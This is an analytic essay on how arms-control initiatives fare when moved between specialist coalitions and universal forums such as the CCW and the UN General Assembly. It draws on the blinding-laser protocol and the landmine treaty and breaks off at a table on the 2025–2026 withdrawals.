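# What happens to specialist technology initiatives when universal bodies take them over

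## Specialist coalitions, universal bodies and how work passes between them

International rules for a new technology often begin with a few governments, scientists or campaigners who take up a single problem. Later the problem may pass to a forum that every state can join, such as the General Assembly of the United Nations (UN). Diplomats and scholars disagree about the effects of this move. A universal body gives every country a seat, which makes its decisions harder to dismiss as the work of a small group. But its members include states that want no rules, and many such bodies can act only if no member objects. Governments now have to choose between the two kinds of forum for artificial intelligence (AI), where new models appear every few months and treaties usually take years.

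Two arms control cases show how much the results can differ. According to Human Rights Watch (2011), talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended on 3 May 1996 without a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The CCW is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, and its members can make decisions only when nobody objects. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW, and a conference in Oslo finished the text in September 1997. The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with little or no human control, since 2014. In November 2026 they pledged to develop new rules within two years, but Farge (2026) reported that they left open whether those rules would be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the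 conference had agreed no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The comparison makes the coalition look somewhat more effective than it was. Most of the governments in Oslo already wanted a ban, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting treaty. Russia and the United States also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, and in the CCW their opposition was enough to block such rules.

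### Who takes part, who pays and who sets the agenda

A specialist initiative is a process on one issue, run by a limited group of states, experts or organisations that chose to take part. Its hosts largely set the agenda. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, set the aim and one-year deadline of the landmine talks known as the Ottawa Process. Fifty states took part in the opening conference, with Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa among the like-minded, according to *International Strategy Conference*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) records that Norway, which hosted the last round, announced draft rules of procedure at the end of the preceding meeting in Brussels. Funding was voluntary. The convention's chronology lists meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels,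 each with its own host, and Human Rights Watch recalls that governments sponsored some of the campaign's events and non-governmental organisations sponsored others.

The General Assembly works on the opposite principle. All 193 UN members belong to it, and each has one vote and may propose resolutions. Under *Chapter IV* of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, members also share the UN's expenses in proportions the Assembly fixes. Important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other matters need a simple majority. Votes are routine in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work for the UN's disarmament office, count 63 drafts that the committee adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session, 49 of them after a vote. No single state can block a resolution, but resolutions on disarmament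 are recommendations, and a state that voted against one may carry on as before. The Assembly's main practical power in arms control is to convene a conference, commission a report or set up a working group over the objections of a minority.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva shows that a small body can also be slow. Under its rules of procedure, it is open to 65 states, including the nuclear-weapon states. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), it decides by consensus and adopts its own agenda after considering the General Assembly's recommendations. Six member states hold its presidency in turn each year. Its budget is part of the UN's, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington. Its last substantive negotiation produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has negotiated nothing of substance since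 then because its members disagree about which subject to negotiate next, and that choice also requires consensus.

Any state may join the CCW, which makes decisions by consensus, and 128 had done so by November 2026. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and rules on particular weapons in five binding protocols that states join separately. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) listed 125 parties to the convention in January 2021, 109 to its protocol on blinding lasers and 96 to its protocol on explosives left behind by wars. The parties share the cost of their meetings and set the agenda together at a yearly meeting and at a larger review conference about every five years.

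The CCW also decides procedure by consensus, so a single state can hold up a meeting before it discusses any substance. In 2024 Russia obstructed the annual meeting over civil society participation, and the meeting had to continue informally, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group. The group reported that the 2025 meeting, held in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 review conference, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

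Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) do much of the detailed work. The name covers two kinds of group. The UN's groups on cyber security had between 15 and 25 selected members, while the CCW's group on autonomous weapons is open to every party to the convention. Ebo and Prizeman point out that UN expert groups formally only advise the Secretary-General, but states have increasingly used them to negotiate when the main bodies made no progress. By established practice every member must agree to the recommendations, and a single expert has sometimes prevented a report.

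### Consensus, two-thirds and simple majority

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. This is weaker than unanimity, because a state may dislike a text and still let it pass. Ebo and Prizeman describe how some governments explain their reservations for the record, while others "dissociate" themselves from particular paragraphs. In July 2025, for example, the United States dissociated itself from parts of a UN working group's final report on cyber security. When one delegation blocks a decision, others that share its view can keep quiet and let it take the blame, so a lone objector is poor evidence that everyone else agreed.

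The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, comes close to an experiment because the same text was put to two voting rules within weeks. The negotiating conference worked by consensus, so a single objection could block the treaty, and in March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Some delegates argued that support so broad amounted to consensus anyway, but the conference's president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so defeating the treaty there would have taken 53 of the 157 votes cast under a two-thirds rule, or 79 under a simple majority. Both forums were open to all UN members, so the different outcomes came from the voting rule rather than the membership.

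Conferences that are allowed to vote often do not. The Oslo landmine conference allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a similar rule, which requires a 48-hour pause before the vote, but they have never used it to adopt a decision, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed outcome. Most governments thought an outcome without the nuclear powers would carry little weight. Meetings of the parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may also vote, but up to early 2026 they had taken every decision by consensus.

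The veto in the CCW rests on custom. Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention says later protocols should be adopted "in the same manner", without using the word consensus, as Disarmament Insight (2011) observed. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the episode had created no rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Rosert proposes that members still aim for consensus but fall back on a two-thirds vote of all members if they cannot reach it. With 128 parties, that means 86 votes. The roughly 100 countries that backed binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026 would have been enough if nearly all of them were parties.

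It is less clear how much majority voting would achieve. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a vote would have produced one that did not bind its opponents. Rosert argues for the reform partly to keep opponents in the talks, where years of hearing the same arguments may shift their position. But Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with drawing the militarily important states into the CCW, and nobody knows whether those states would stay in a forum where they could be outvoted.

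### Mandates

Before a body can negotiate, its members must agree on a mandate, a text that defines what it may do, for how long and for what purpose. The exact wording matters a great deal. In 2023 the CCW's parties told their expert group on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to CCW (2025), an official document of the convention. The group could describe what a treaty might contain but had no authority to draft one. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat called this wording a "carefully crafted formula".

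For contrast, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the mandate that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed in October 2026, which called for an expert group, 25 days of negotiation in 2027, and a draft protocol by the end of that year's work. The parties finally accepted a text that has them "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Rosert's legal point about custom helps little here, because the parties wrote consensus into the mandate.

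### Five ways for work to move

Absorption, the passing of an issue from a specialist initiative to a universal body, takes four forms. Exit runs the other way.

| Movement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Campaigners or states bring an unsettled issue into a universal body for negotiation | Campaigners took up autonomous weapons in 2012, and CCW talks began in 2014 |
| Endorsement | A universal body adopts a text that specialists have already finished | The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, after the Conference on Disarmament, with its limited membership, had negotiated it |
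| Replacement | An open forum succeeds a restricted one on the same subject | UN talks on cyber security moved from small expert groups to a working group open to all members |
| Handover | A specialist initiative closes and leaves its work to a universal body | The Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016 and passed tasks to the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Exit | A coalition leaves a universal body and negotiates on its own | Governments left the CCW to write the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 |

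Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW, although people often cite them as successes of absorption. In both cases some CCW members opposed a ban and could block one because decisions required consensus, so the governments that wanted a ban went elsewhere and worked with non-governmental organisations. The confusion is understandable, since the UN Secretary-General is the official keeper of both treaties and the General Assembly votes every year in their support, but these roles began only after the negotiations had ended. The two Norwegian venues are also easy to confuse. The Oslo conference of 1997 was for the landmine treaty, while the "Oslo Process" of 2007 and 2008 produced the one on cluster munitions.

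The test ban treaty shows how much an endorsement can depend on circumstances. India would not accept the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against it. Russia agreed to this only as an exception, and Australia itself told the Assembly that the step should not set a precedent.

### Four measures

Cases as different as landmines and AI can be compared by asking who took part in each, how strict the text was, how long it took, and what states then did.

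The number of member states matters less than whether the states that make or use the technology are among them. By Rosert's figures, the landmine treaty had 164 parties in January 2021, compared with the CCW's 125, but still lacked the largest military powers. A text's strictness depends on whether it is binding, whether it prohibits or only advises, and who bears the duties. Rosert considers the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war weak, although it is binding, because it makes the contaminated country responsible for clearance rather than the country that used the weapons.

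Durations are easy to manipulate by choosing a different starting point. The landmine text took eleven months from Canada's invitation, sixteen from the end of the CCW talks and about two years from the opening of the review conference where those talks took place. The fairest measure runs from when a group first tries to agree on rules to when it adopts a text, with time lost in an earlier forum shown separately.

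What states do after an agreement is adopted is the hardest to establish, because it includes joining, carrying out the obligations and sometimes leaving, as several European states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026. Adoption by a universal body is weak evidence of how states will act. In 2023 a UN working group open to all members adopted a voluntary framework on the safe management of ammunition, but Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from it. Two years later Russia told a preparatory meeting that it did not consider itself bound by the framework and did not intend to comply with it.

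## What theory predicts about ambition, membership and consensus

The CCW's failure to ban landmines in 1996 fits a prediction that Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, made in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. Underdal argued that if a rule needs the agreement of every significant party, and each party considers the rule only on its own merits, states will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious programme. According to Hovi and Sprinz's 2006 paper, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of all the states it applies to, that governments weigh the consequences they expect, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

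Environmental agreements rely on unanimity or consensus more often in practice than under their formal rules. In a database that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper and 79 per cent of those actually used.

Underdal allowed for exceptions, since arguments, payments and political pressure can move a reluctant government. In 1998 Underdal added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect although the United States had repudiated it. Which parties are pivotal depends on the problem. A country that gives up landmines prevents deaths and injuries whatever its neighbours do, but a limit meant to slow a race achieves little if the leader ignores it.

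Reluctant states sometimes give way. In the 1980s European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations under a unanimity rule, and Britain wanted the weakest limits. It conceded after the other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated. A consensus text should therefore be about as strict as the most reluctant state will tolerate, unless other governments compensate that state, isolate it or go ahead without it.

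A chair can also influence the result by choosing the order of decisions. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two states, one cautious and one ambitious, that would both accept either a strict or a mild rule rather than have none. If the strict rule comes up first, the cautious state can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If the mild rule comes up first, the ambitious state can veto it and get the strict one. Changing the order does not help against a state that wants no rule at all.

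### Starting small or starting broad

Scholars call an agreement broad if it has many members and deep if it demands a lot of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that organisations which start small and then grow tend to become deeper than those that start with many members. For example, if eleven states, ranked from the keenest on strict rules to the least keen, chose one common rule by majority vote, they would settle on the preference of the sixth state. The five keenest alone would settle on that of the third, and could admit others later, once those states were ready to accept the stricter rule. No state has a veto in this example, so majority voting alone would not remove the trade-off between breadth and depth.

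Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that the result depends on requiring every member to follow the same policy. Two states that care about a polluted sea need not pollute more to attract a third that cares less, because the third wants a generous limit for itself and gains nothing from generous limits for the others.

In Gilligan's model, a treaty with more members can also achieve deeper cuts. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each country, and members punish cheating by temporarily suspending their own cuts. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the four lowers the world total from 6 to about 3.5. A treaty among all five lowers it to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts only to 1.34, because its cut makes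 the others willing to cut more.

The fifth state would still rather stay out and enjoy the cleaner water for free. The model prevents this by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. Unanimity here has the opposite effect from the one Underdal described, because a state that refuses is left with no treaty to benefit from. The argument fails if that state prefers having no treaty, as opponents of a weapons ban usually do.

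A weapons ban imposes an identical policy on all members, since each must give up the weapon. The trade-off should therefore be sharpest for bans and milder for rules that can vary by country, such as reporting duties or limits on stockpiles. The CCW's separate protocols seem to ease the trade-off only partly, because a state that would never join a protocol can still block its text.

Evidence from existing agreements suggests that some kinds of depth deter states more than others. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) treats depth as several separate features of a treaty. It reports that fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but that monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures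 tended to raise it as well.

Trade offers a less encouraging example. Gilligan points out that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) invited countries widely in 1947 without worrying that protectionist members would weaken it. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that as membership of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), grew, each did less to promote trade among its members. In an earlier version, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge attributed the decline to bargaining by consensus. Much else about world trade changed as membership grew, so the cause is harder to establish than the decline itself. Gilligan could still be right about how such bodies begin, even if Bearce and colleagues are right about what happens to them later.

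### An invented example

In an invented example, states A, B, C, D and E would accept common rules of strictness 10, 8, 7, 3 and 1, and they hold 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 per cent of a risky technology. The effect of an agreement is its strictness multiplied by the share of the technology it covers.

| Agreement | Strictness | Share covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club of A, B and C | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
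| All five by consensus | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five, after E moves to 3 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Club of A, B and C, with a weaker universal rule for D and E | 7 and 1 | 30% and 70% | 2.8 |

The club does twice as well as the consensus agreement, although it leaves out 70 per cent of the technology. The universal agreement would do better than the club if its strictness passed 2.1. D already accepts 3, so the other governments only need to move E from 1 to just above 2.1, and do not need to bring it close to their own position. If nothing will move E, further meetings of all five are a poor use of time.

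The club's lead also depends on its share of the technology. If the technology spread until the three keen states held only 10 per cent of it, their effect would fall to 0.7, below even the weak consensus rule, although none of them had relaxed its laws. This is one reason to be careful with advice to start small. For climate agreements, Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, also recommended fewer participants, but the most important countries rather than the most committed. In the invented case, the most important countries are D and E. Together they would achieve 0.7 at E's preferred level and 2.1 if E moved to 3, the same as the three keen states achieve with their original share.

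The last row of the table shows that a strict club inside a weak universal agreement does better than either alone, provided that the club survives the larger negotiation. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also presents a model in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

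The arithmetic leaves out time. Suppose the club needs one year to agree and the universal rule of strictness 3 needs six. Adding up the effects year by year, the universal rule would catch up only after nearly 18 years, by which time the technology might be quite different. The arithmetic also leaves out the club's influence on non-members, who may be shamed into restraint or may expand to fill the gap. It leaves out legitimacy too, and the other states may find it easier to reject a rule later if only three states wrote it. Finally, multiplying strictness by share assumes that partial coverage gives partial protection. If a single careless holder could cause the harm, E's position would matter far more than its 40 per cent share suggests.

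### Choosing the forum

Governments also choose where to negotiate. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) describes what they do when several bodies deal with the same subject. Forum shopping means picking the body most likely to give a favourable decision on a particular question. Regime shifting, which is more ambitious, means moving an issue between bodies to reshape the wider system of rules. Strategic inconsistency means creating a contradictory rule in a second forum so that a government can choose which to follow.

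The legal scholar Laurence Helfer gives an example of regime shifting. Developing countries disliked TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, but had lost the argument within the WTO. They encouraged other bodies, including the World Health Organization, to speak about the balance between patents and public health, and then cited those statements at the WTO. The main requirements of TRIPS stayed in place, but these countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders wanted.

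Opponents of a rule can shift forums too, and may welcome moving an issue to a body where they hold a veto. Campaigners face the same choice of forum, and Rosert and her colleague Frank Sauer have argued that the strategy behind earlier weapons bans was a poor fit for autonomous weapons. Coalitions also tend to leave a forum when they expect to succeed elsewhere, which is another reason their record looks better than that of the forums they left.

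A departure can also harm the forum left behind. Alter and Meunier report Christina Davis's finding that regional trade deals settled the easier questions, which made WTO negotiations harder and left fewer participants with a direct stake in them. Judith Kelley found more mixed results from competition between election monitors. Having several monitors offered a way around deadlock in any one organisation, but governments could invite friendly ones and use conflicting reports to defend suspect elections. Alter and Meunier expect such effects only where states disagree. When governments agree on the problem and the remedy, they soon resolve contradictions between forums.

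### What a universal body can change

These theories suggest six ways in which a universal body can weaken an initiative, each of which leaves traces in the diplomatic record.

| Change | How it weakens the initiative | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | One objector stops what a coalition would have agreed | A provision disappears after one or two states oppose it |
| Widened scope | New subjects bring new objections and take up meeting time | A narrow proposal becomes one item in a general discussion |
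| Changed membership | States that avoided the initiative gain a say in its future | Former opponents help to draft the text |
| Weaker verbs in the mandate | Members may "consider" a subject but not "negotiate" a rule | Successive drafts ask for less |
| Exclusion of outside experts | Diplomats lose technical advice and public pressure | States block accreditation or close meetings |
| Repeated renewal | Members extend the talks instead of finishing them | Several mandates pass without an agreed text |

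Wider scope can help as well. Underdal's law assumes that governments judge a proposal on its own merits. When negotiations cover more subjects, governments can make trades, and a state may accept a rule it dislikes in return for another it wants. New members are less likely to help. In political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, adding another party whose consent is necessary either reduces the chance of change or leaves it the same.

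Losing outside experts can also damage working relationships within an initiative. According to Alter and Meunier, people who meet repeatedly in small groups learn to trust one another and become more willing to experiment and take risks. Such groups can also become insular and miss what happens outside them, which is a reason to widen membership somewhat.

Renewing a mandate suits states that oppose a rule, since more talks do them little harm. When the mandate expires, a single objecting state can end the process, so supporters may accept weaker wording to keep it going.

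Moving an initiative to a universal body also has possible gains, including legitimacy, because every country gets a seat, and reach, because it brings in countries that a club never invited or could not attract. Neither guarantees that more countries will accept obligations. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* uses the term "participation deficit" for the tendency of some affected countries to stay out of treaties that need their consent.

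A more practical benefit is a secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings and keep records. A coalition that relies on volunteer hosts can lose momentum when a minister leaves office or a sponsor runs out of money. Staff with a regular budget can keep working when this happens and provide the kind of assistance that Bernauer and colleagues associate with higher participation.

When a decision stays in force until it is repealed, a veto can also help the states that support it. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. Any of the five permanent members could have blocked them at the start, but afterwards any of the five could block their removal. Where repeal needs consensus, the most enthusiastic state can keep a rule in force even if all the others want to drop it. This makes it worthwhile to get even a modest rule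 adopted, but it is risky for fast-moving technologies. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf warned in 1988 that a policy adopted unanimously can become outdated when circumstances change and yet survive as long as one member prefers it.

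## Blinding lasers and landmines, from 1980 to the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The CCW's first review conference dealt with two weapons under the same consensus rule and banned only one. It met in Vienna in September and October 1995, and in Geneva in January and April–May 1996. At the first session, delegates banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Anti-personnel landmines were the reason for the conference, but delegates only tightened the restrictions on them, and the governments that wanted a ban wrote one outside the CCW.

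France had asked for the conference in February 1993. The protocol on mines that governments adopted with the CCW in 1980 limited how armies could lay them, but it did not cover civil wars, where mines were doing much of their harm. Most governments did not want lasers to distract from the mine problem. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, credits persistent Swedish pressure for the clause that let the conference consider new protocols.

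### The Red Cross expert meetings

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most others thought they were science fiction. Sweden then raised the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee and met the same indifference. Every UN member could have taken up the matter there, but few knew enough about it to have an opinion.

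The ICRC set out to change this with four expert meetings between 1989 and April 1991. The experts first considered whether armies were likely to acquire the weapons in quantity and whether the beams would usually blind people. They then examined the technical and medical evidence, and afterward compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. At the last meeting they disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding with lasers, but a large majority recommended a new protocol to the CCW. The ICRC sent the full findings to every state and later condensed them into an eight-page brochure for ministries and the press.

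By January 1995, when the CCW's preparatory group of governmental experts met for the last time, 25 countries supported a protocol. The chairman's draft prohibited using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. It also included a ban on producing such weapons, in square brackets to show that the wording was disputed. Britain and France worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident, for instance with a range-finder, might be accused of doing so deliberately. Only the United States opposed having any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

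### Why the United States changed its position

Since the conference was likely to decide by consensus, the campaign for a ban needed American support, and it won that support within eight months. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, many previously unknown to the public. It drew attention to the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser about to enter production. According to an army legal review, the weapon could burn a person's retinas from up to 3,000 feet. That year the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers, which made it harder to argue that the problem was remote. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defence, William Perry, asking for a policy against blinding.

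Perry announced on 1 September that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. On 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled the laser rifle. Arkin reports that the rifle was expected to become a $250 million programme.

Doswald-Beck regards the Human Rights Watch report and the letters from Congress as major causes of the change. Her employer had campaigned for the ban, so she may have been inclined to think the campaign decisive. The Pentagon also had little to lose. Jan Lodal, a senior official there, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The initial contract for the rifle covered only 20 weapons. The campaign probably mattered because it forced senior officials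 to ask whether the army needed these weapons, and they concluded that it did not.

### What the protocol prohibits

American policy determined the scope of the ban. A few of the states most concerned met privately on 3 October, settled the wording of the most disputed articles and told the rest that no other version was possible. Like Perry's announcement, the protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The United States did accept an ICRC proposal that a weapon be illegal even if blinding were only one of its combat functions.

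Lasers aimed at optical equipment are exempt. This is a large exception, because binoculars and gunsights concentrate a beam and make the injury worse (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). The ban on production disappeared, although the protocol forbids transferring the weapons to anyone else. Many governments said they would have preferred a stricter text. As Underdal's law predicts, the protocol went only as far as the most reluctant important state would accept. There would have been no protocol if that state had not softened its position since January.

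Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, also recounts an attempt to narrow the ban after its adoption. In November 1995 an American army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, wrote that governments had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this reading the following May. Doubts about dazzling lasers, which are supposed to blind only temporarily, lasted longer. In *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon how it would prevent soldiers from using these lasers to blind people permanently.

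The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was used on the battlefield. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited the protocol as a precedent. China and Russia joined within a few years and the United States in 2009, and no government is known to have used a prohibited laser in war since. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged these weapons to be of limited military use, so it is hard to say how much restraint the protocol has required.

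### Landmines in Geneva

Landmines were much harder to ban by consensus. Armies had relied on them for decades and held hundreds of millions in stock. China, India, Pakistan and Russia all wanted to keep them, and the United States wanted to keep the kinds its own forces considered safe, so changing one government's mind would not have been enough.

The conference adopted Amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. It covers civil wars, which the 1980 version did not, and it prohibits anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. States may use mines that do not destroy themselves only in fenced, marked and guarded areas. Scattered mines, such as those dropped by aircraft, must destroy or disable themselves within a set time. States could postpone the requirements on detection and self-destruction for up to nine years.

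These rules favoured armies that could afford newer mines. They also relied on soldiers to guard minefields in wartime and remember where the mines were, and many civilians were dying because soldiers had not done so. A ban is simpler to check, since any mine is evidence of a breach.

### Canada's invitation and the vote in Oslo

At the end of the Ottawa meeting in October 1996, Lloyd Axworthy surprised most of the delegations by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that did not yet exist. A core group including Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland divided the work. Austria wrote the draft treaty, and the others hosted meetings and lobbied in their own regions.

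The organisers also decided who could vote. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration supporting a complete ban. Only governments that endorsed it could take part fully in the Oslo conference in September, though others could attend as observers. China, India and Russia did not join the negotiation. Provisions could be decided by a two-thirds vote if necessary, so with about ninety full participants, an opponent would have needed some thirty allies to block one.

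The United States endorsed the declaration late and arrived in Oslo with a list of requests. It wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where its forces relied on mines to slow a North Korean attack, and a nine-year transition period. It also wanted stronger verification, an easier way out of the treaty in wartime, and an exemption for the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines to keep enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. The conference's chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, gave the American delegation an extra day to find support, but it did not find enough. On 17 September it withdrew its proposals, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

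The other participants could have accepted the exceptions to gain the most powerful member, but they feared that every government would then ask for one of its own. It would have been awkward to grant an exemption for Korea and refuse one to other countries with tense borders. The American requests would have limited what an agreement in the CCW could contain, but in Oslo they lacked a majority.

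In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997. Each party promises never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its land, though the clearance deadline can be extended. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

### The attempt in the Conference on Disarmament

While the Ottawa Process was under way, the United States tried to start a separate negotiation in the Conference on Disarmament. Clinton announced the plan in January 1997, and Britain and France also favoured this forum. Their main argument, a reasonable one, was that a rule written there might bind China and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles and belonged to the Conference but were staying away from the Ottawa meetings.

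The talks never began, because many non-aligned countries would not accept new subjects unless the conference also took up nuclear disarmament. Mexico, a member of Canada's core group, objected to a second negotiation that could weaken the first. In June 1997 the conference appointed an Australian diplomat, John Campbell, to consult members about whether and how to discuss landmines, but his consultations produced no mandate. A later proposal to ban only the export of mines also failed.

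Supporters of a complete ban therefore used the consensus rule too, in their case to keep a weaker process from starting. After December 1997 they had even less reason to negotiate a partial measure. Axworthy's deadline mattered because governments would still have been waiting years later if they had agreed to let the larger forum try first.

### The treaty's record

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly report on compliance, *Landmine Monitor*. The 2026 edition counts 162 parties to the treaty, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Landmine Monitor* (2025) reported that 94 of them had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine have not finished, although their deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010. The treaty allows parties to keep some mines for training and research, and 62 do,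 including some that have destroyed their stocks.

Clearance has been slower. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five finished in those eleven years. Of the 32 parties that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working for at least 20 years, twice the time the treaty originally gave them. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the area cleared worldwide in 2025 at 163 square kilometres, with 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed.

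The casualties recorded by *Landmine Monitor* fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, the lowest year, and had risen to 19 a day by 2025. Of the 6,929 casualties recorded in 2025, 84 per cent were civilians.

These numbers are an imperfect measure of the treaty, because they include people hurt by other unexploded munitions and by mines that armed groups make themselves. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Most of the increase also comes from countries that have not joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar with 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria with 1,602, accounted for half of the world total. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024.

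The 2026 edition reports new use by the armed forces of five countries: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine. Of these, only Ukraine is a party to the treaty. Thailand has accused Cambodia, also a party, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Armed groups that cannot join the treaty used mines in another twelve countries, most of which are parties.

### Influence on states outside the treaty

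The political scientist Adam Bower argued in 2015 that the treaty's social power changes the conduct even of non-members. In his account, a rule that most countries accept makes mines disreputable, so governments outside the treaty avoid using them openly or feel obliged to justify themselves when they do. If he is right, the absence of the great powers matters less than both their critics and their admirers assume.

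Some of the evidence supports this. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines. *Landmine Monitor* now lists only twelve producers, all outside the treaty, and describes only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as actively producing or developing the mines. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it barely used the weapon after the 1991 Gulf War, and successive administrations described their policies by how closely they matched the treaty's terms.

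It is harder to show that the treaty was the cause. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the campaign that led to the treaty deserves some of the credit that Bower gives to the treaty. Some producers may also have stopped production because their customers had signed. The treaty's influence has been weakest where armies thought mines would help them. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and in November and December 2024 the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine, apparently reversing its 32-year-old export policy.

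### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No country had left the treaty before 2025, when five gave notice within two months. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice.

| Country | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
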